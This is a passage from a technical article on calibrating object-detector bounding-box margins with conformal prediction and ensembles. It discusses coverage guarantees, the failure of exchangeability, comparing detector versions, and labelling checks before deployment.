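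This covers one edge, but a useful margin has to cover all four. If each edge falls outside its interval 10% of the time, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one edge outside. Setting coverage to 97.5% for each edge guarantees at least 90% for the whole box. Timans and colleagues get narrower intervals with a less conservative correction, which accounts for the fact that errors on the four edges tend to occur together.

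The predicted class can also be wrong, in which case the program would use the wrong class's q. To prevent this, a separate conformal step first produces a set of classes that contains the true one with 99% probability. The program then uses the largest q of any class in the set. This makes the intervals wider but keeps the coverage for misclassified objects.

On the driving dataset BDD100K, the ensemble intervals reached the 90% target for each class. On COCO, a conformal method that gives all boxes of a class the same margins covered 88% of the true boxes, with intervals averaging 55 pixels wide. The raw intervals of a five-member ensemble averaged 12 pixels and covered 21%.

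The guarantee can require intervals too wide to be useful. An interval of 55 pixels is wider than many small objects, so it would be little help to a gripper. A better detector reduced the average width to 42 pixels.

The ensemble's spread helps set a suitable margin width for each box. On BDD100K, fixed margins covered large objects much less often than small ones. Margins scaled by the spread covered objects of different sizes more evenly, but were slightly wider on average.

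Ries and colleagues scale the margins with a single network's learned variance instead of an ensemble, which they consider to require too much computation. Compared with fixed margins, this raised the IoU between the widened box and the true one from 75.0% to 80.4% on KITTI, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%. They had set a coverage target of 90% for each edge, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box.

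### Where the coverage guarantee stops

The coverage rate is an average over all boxes of a class, so it does not guarantee coverage for each box. If all members misplace a box in the same way, its margin is zero, whatever the value of q. Wider margins on other boxes can still keep the average at 90%. The guarantee also excludes missed objects and boxes that overlap the ground truth too little to count as a match.

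It also requires new images to resemble the calibration images. More precisely, the calibration boxes and new boxes must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that real data often violate this condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found in tests on medical images that coverage could fall below its target when only the mix of classes changed. Moving a detector from a suburb to a city centre with many more bicycles could likewise push any coverage rate that combines all classes below its target.

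Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on BDD100K, calibrated its margins on boxes from CODA, a different driving dataset, and tested it on CODA. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed 60%. This shows that a team can restore coverage in a new place with labels from that place, but not whether the old margins would have worked there.

### Comparing detector versions

A team could use a measure of agreement, such as the Cumulative Consensus Score, to decide whether a new version of its detector is better. But consistent mistakes don't lower such a score, and a wrong choice would affect every machine that gets the update.

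Using disagreement to choose which images to label is safer. If the old and new versions return the same boxes for an image, they make the same errors on it, so labelling it can't show which version makes fewer. The team can run both versions on thousands of unlabelled images, label a random sample of those on which they differ, and count each version's errors. This shows which version makes fewer errors, but it doesn't give the mAP of either, because the sample leaves out the images on which they agree.

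### Checks before use

Testing the signal requires a random sample of images from the place where the detector will work, with every object labelled. Images that the ensemble selected for training are not a fair sample, as the difference between the two rows of NVIDIA's comparison illustrates. Reviewing only flagged boxes isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how many wrong boxes the threshold failed to flag.

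High disagreement between ensemble members is worth computing only if it catches more errors than low confidence does, or different ones. A team can test this by flagging the same number of boxes with each signal and comparing the errors in the two sets.

Results are best reported separately by box size, because a threshold that works overall may flag mostly small boxes, and coverage may average 90% but be poor for large ones. COCO's usual bands are small (area below 32 by 32 pixels), medium (up to 96 by 96 pixels) and large (anything bigger).

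**Count missed objects separately.** A team should report how many objects every member missed, and how many only some members found.

The right threshold can change with a new camera, city or season, or when any ensemble member is retrained, so it needs rechecking on fresh labels. This takes many labels when errors are rare. If the sample contains 100 wrong boxes and the threshold catches 60 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If 5% of boxes are wrong, finding those 100 takes about 2,000 labelled boxes. Neighbouring video frames tend to repeat the same errors, so a sample drawn from them needs to be larger.
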